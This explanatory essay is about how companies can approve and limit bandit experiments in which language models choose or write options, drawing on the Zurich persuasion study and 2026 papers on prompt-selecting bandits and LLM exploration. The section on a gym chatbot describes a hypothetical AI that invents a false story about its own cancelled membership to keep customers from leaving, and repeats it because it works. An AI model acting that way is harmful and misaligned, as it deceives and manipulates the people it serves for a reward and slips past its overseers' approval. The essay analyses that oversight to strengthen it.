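The researchers argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, because malicious actors could already use the same methods to manipulate elections. They later apologised and decided not to publish. Replying to the moderators' complaint, the ethics commission called the risks minimal, although the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university has since promised stricter review and says it will coordinate with online communities before such experiments. These measures should help with plans that reviewers see, but not with changes that researchers later make without reporting them.

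### When a language model writes the options

Chen and colleagues describe research in which language models help define a bandit's options. This needn't cause a problem for headlines, since a model could draft twenty and an editor could approve twelve before the bandit starts.

If the model writes each reply during the conversation, the company has no finished text to approve in advance. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reading them all would take 833 hours a day, enough work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts, and every user would have to wait for approval. The company can approve the instructions that the model receives, but an instruction such as "be encouraging" allows the model to reassure a nervous student and also to praise a terrible business plan.

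### Choosing among approved instructions

Two designs from 2026 keep the bandit's choice within a fixed set while a language model writes the words. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, use a contextual bandit to choose one of 90 sets of standing instructions, or system prompts. The model's own parameters never change. For each question, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It matches the question to a group of similar questions.
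2. It combines that group's results with those of other groups only where the evidence suggests that they are alike in both usefulness and safety.
3. It chooses the prompt with the highest score under a form of UCB.
4. Two other models rate the reply for usefulness and safety, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

The second step matters because questions with similar wording can carry very different risks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking how to make a cake and asking how to make a bomb.

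The reward combines average usefulness $u$ and average safety $s$, with a weight $w$ that the company sets:

$$\mu = wu + (1-w)s.$$

Suppose a permissive prompt scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If usefulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the cautious prompt wins by 0.81 to 0.62 when $w$ is 0.3, and the permissive one wins by 0.82 to 0.66 when $w$ is 0.8. So a person who approves both prompts but lets somebody else set the weight has not decided how cautious the chatbot will be.

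Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 questions from public datasets, with a small language model and no real users. Total reward was 5.04% higher than with the strongest competing method, and 10.98% higher than with the best method that didn't group questions. But in a separate comparison over 5,000 rounds, the new method earned 2,623 and a simple epsilon-greedy rule earned 2,620, a difference smaller than the margins of error. The new method's advantage was clearer when it learned from earlier data and then answered new questions without further learning.

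The algorithm begins by choosing prompts at random, although Zhang and colleagues themselves call random exploration unacceptable when the stakes are high. They suggest learning from existing records first, which should shorten the random stage. Until that stage ends, any user might receive any of the 90 prompts, so an approver should either make sure every prompt is acceptable for every user or restrict who can receive the ones that aren't.

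*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FABLE, a bandit that learns how an AI agent should work for a particular user. In the main test, FABLE had two options for how much of the conversation to use, three for how to gather information and three for the style of reply, which makes 18 combinations. The surrounding system removes any prohibited combination before the bandit explores.

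Removing an option before sampling is safer than penalising it, because FABLE uses Thompson sampling, which can still choose a penalised option by chance. Suppose a prohibited option has an average score of −0.5 after the penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best permitted option has a known score of 0.2. FABLE would still choose the prohibited option about 8% of the time.

Jin and colleagues tested FABLE with simulated customers of an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank. With FABLE, a score for matching each customer's preferred reply length rose from 0.435 to 0.717. Task success rose from 60.8% to 62.5%, but the margin of error for that change runs from a fall of 4.6 percentage points to a rise of 7.9, so the test doesn't show that the agent became better at completing tasks.

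Most of the gain in matching preferences came from using customers' stated preferences rather than from exploration. A version that started from those preferences and never learned from customers' reactions scored 0.693, achieving about nine-tenths of the improvement. For a preference as simple as reply length, a company may do nearly as well by asking customers.

In both designs, a person could read the whole list in an afternoon. But the lists contain instructions, and the language model can still write something false or manipulative while following an approved one. FABLE also assumes that somebody has written the prohibitions correctly. Zhang and colleagues plan to let their system generate new prompts as it runs, so its list may not stay fixed. That might improve the replies, but the prompts are easy to approve only because the list is fixed.

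### When the model decides when to explore

In those designs, an ordinary algorithm decides when to explore. A company could instead give a language model the options and past results and ask it to choose. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) found that the model's exploration then depends on details that shouldn't matter.

They had three models choose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the options' names. Some names were random strings, such as "f4tjo5". Others were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either matched the true order or had the top and bottom names swapped. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

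| Model | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB, which is not given the names, scored 0.15. With misleading names, OLMo chose the worst option every time, even though the rewards in this test did not vary randomly and trying each option once would have revealed the best. Gemini did much better in this test, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the misleading names relied on knowledge of clothes and climate instead of rank.

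The sign of the rewards also affected exploration. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, the averages became −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, but the models generally explored much more. In another test, they forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were far more likely to try another option after a negative reward, while Gemini showed this effect in only one setting. A company that switched from counting points won to counting points lost could therefore unintentionally change how many users receive an experiment.

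These results are preliminary. Austin and colleagues ran each main condition only ten times and the further test 20 times, and they call for more runs before drawing firm statistical conclusions. If a model explores in five runs out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences in the table, but it may explain the smaller ones. The three models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the experiment involved no real users.

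An approver can't rely on a named exploration rate when the model itself decides whether to explore. Under epsilon-greedy, the program follows an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 as a rule, but a company that writes "explore 5% of the time" in a prompt is only making a request. The model might explore on 1% of visits or 30%, and the rate might change when somebody renames an option. Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 test runs, and the result applies only to that wording and that history of results. Austin and colleagues found that telling the models to explore made them try more options, but the effect on regret varied widely between models and tasks.

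A company can use ordinary software to enforce a limit on exploration. The software compares each option the language model suggests with the one the baseline policy would have chosen. It counts any difference as exploration, whatever the reason for it, and uses the baseline once the differences reach 5% of visits. If the company also wants a log for off-policy evaluation, the software should make the final random draw and record the probability of the option drawn.

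### A chatbot invents a persuasion tactic

Suppose a gym's chatbot answers 50,000 cancellation requests a week. It is allowed to offer a discount, suggest a pause or remind customers of benefits they haven't used, but it writes its own replies and learns from whether customers stay. It starts telling some customers that it cancelled its own membership last year and regretted it. The story is false, but 14% of the customers who hear it stay, compared with 10% of the others, so the chatbot tells it more often.

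A company could try to control this in three ways. It could approve a class of options, such as "truthful messages about prices, pauses and benefits", and let the chatbot write anything within that class. It could approve limits and stopping rules, as in the trial of refund replies. Or it could require approval for each new tactic.

The story is false, so the approved class excludes it, but the company needs software to recognise that it's false. If the chatbot tries the story in 2% of conversations and the software catches 95% of those attempts, 50 customers a week still receive it. The software may well do worse on a tactic its developers have never seen. People can also stretch a class, as the Zurich team apparently did with "values-based" arguments.

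Suppose the limit allows new tactics in 1% of conversations. Up to 500 customers a week could then hear the story. A stopping rule based on complaints probably wouldn't stop the tactic, because customers who believe the story have no reason to complain. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations a week has a 39% chance of finding an example in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. By then, about 2,000 customers could have heard the story.

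Requiring fresh approval for each new option is the most reliable way to prevent what happened in the story. The chatbot's idea waits in a queue while customers receive an approved reply, and a competent reviewer rejects the idea within seconds. If the chatbot proposes 40 tactics a week and each takes ten minutes to review, the total is under seven hours. But if every new wording counts as a new option, reading 50,000 replies a week at a minute each would take 21 full-time reviewers.

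| What the company approves | Customers who hear the false story | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A class of options | 50 a week, if the software catches 95% | The software may not recognise a new tactic |
| Limits and stopping rules | Up to 500 a week until somebody notices | Deceived customers don't complain |
| Each new tactic, with fixed wording | None, if the reviewer rejects it | Good ideas have to wait |

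The last row assumes fixed wording because a chatbot that writes freely can introduce a new tactic while using an approved one. To prevent this, the company can let the language model draft new replies but allow the bandit to send only those that a person has approved. Customers then lose replies that fit their exact situation, which is acceptable when the chatbot is trying to talk them out of something. That loss would be too great for a coding assistant, where every suggestion has to be new. There, it makes more sense to approve a class of options with firm limits, provided that programmers can easily undo the result.

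Nobody seems to have compared these ways of approving options on a real product. How well fresh approval works also depends on who gives it, since a manager whose bonus rises with retention may decide that the story is harmless. The Zurich team read all the comments and had a similar incentive to approve them.

### Records that would settle the matter

Companies and universities could settle much of this by publishing records of what they approved and refused, what broke the terms of an approval, and what harm followed. Each record would need to include both the exact options and limits the reviewer saw and what users received, because the Zurich dispute is largely about the difference between the two.

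Suppose a company has recorded 20 cases of serious harm. If 15 came from options that reviewers had approved, the company needs better or more independent reviewers. If 15 came from changes that nobody had reviewed, it needs software that blocks unreviewed changes, and better reviewers would make little difference.

Refusals are harder to interpret. A committee that never refuses anything may be careless, or researchers may bring it only good plans because they expect it to be strict. To find out, a company could have two reviewers judge some of the same requests independently, and include a few plans with known faults. The dates of each request and decision would show whether reviewers keep pace.

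The University of Zurich could start by publishing the April 2024 application and the committee's full reply, which would let outsiders see whether the plan mentioned invented identities and whether the committee objected to them.
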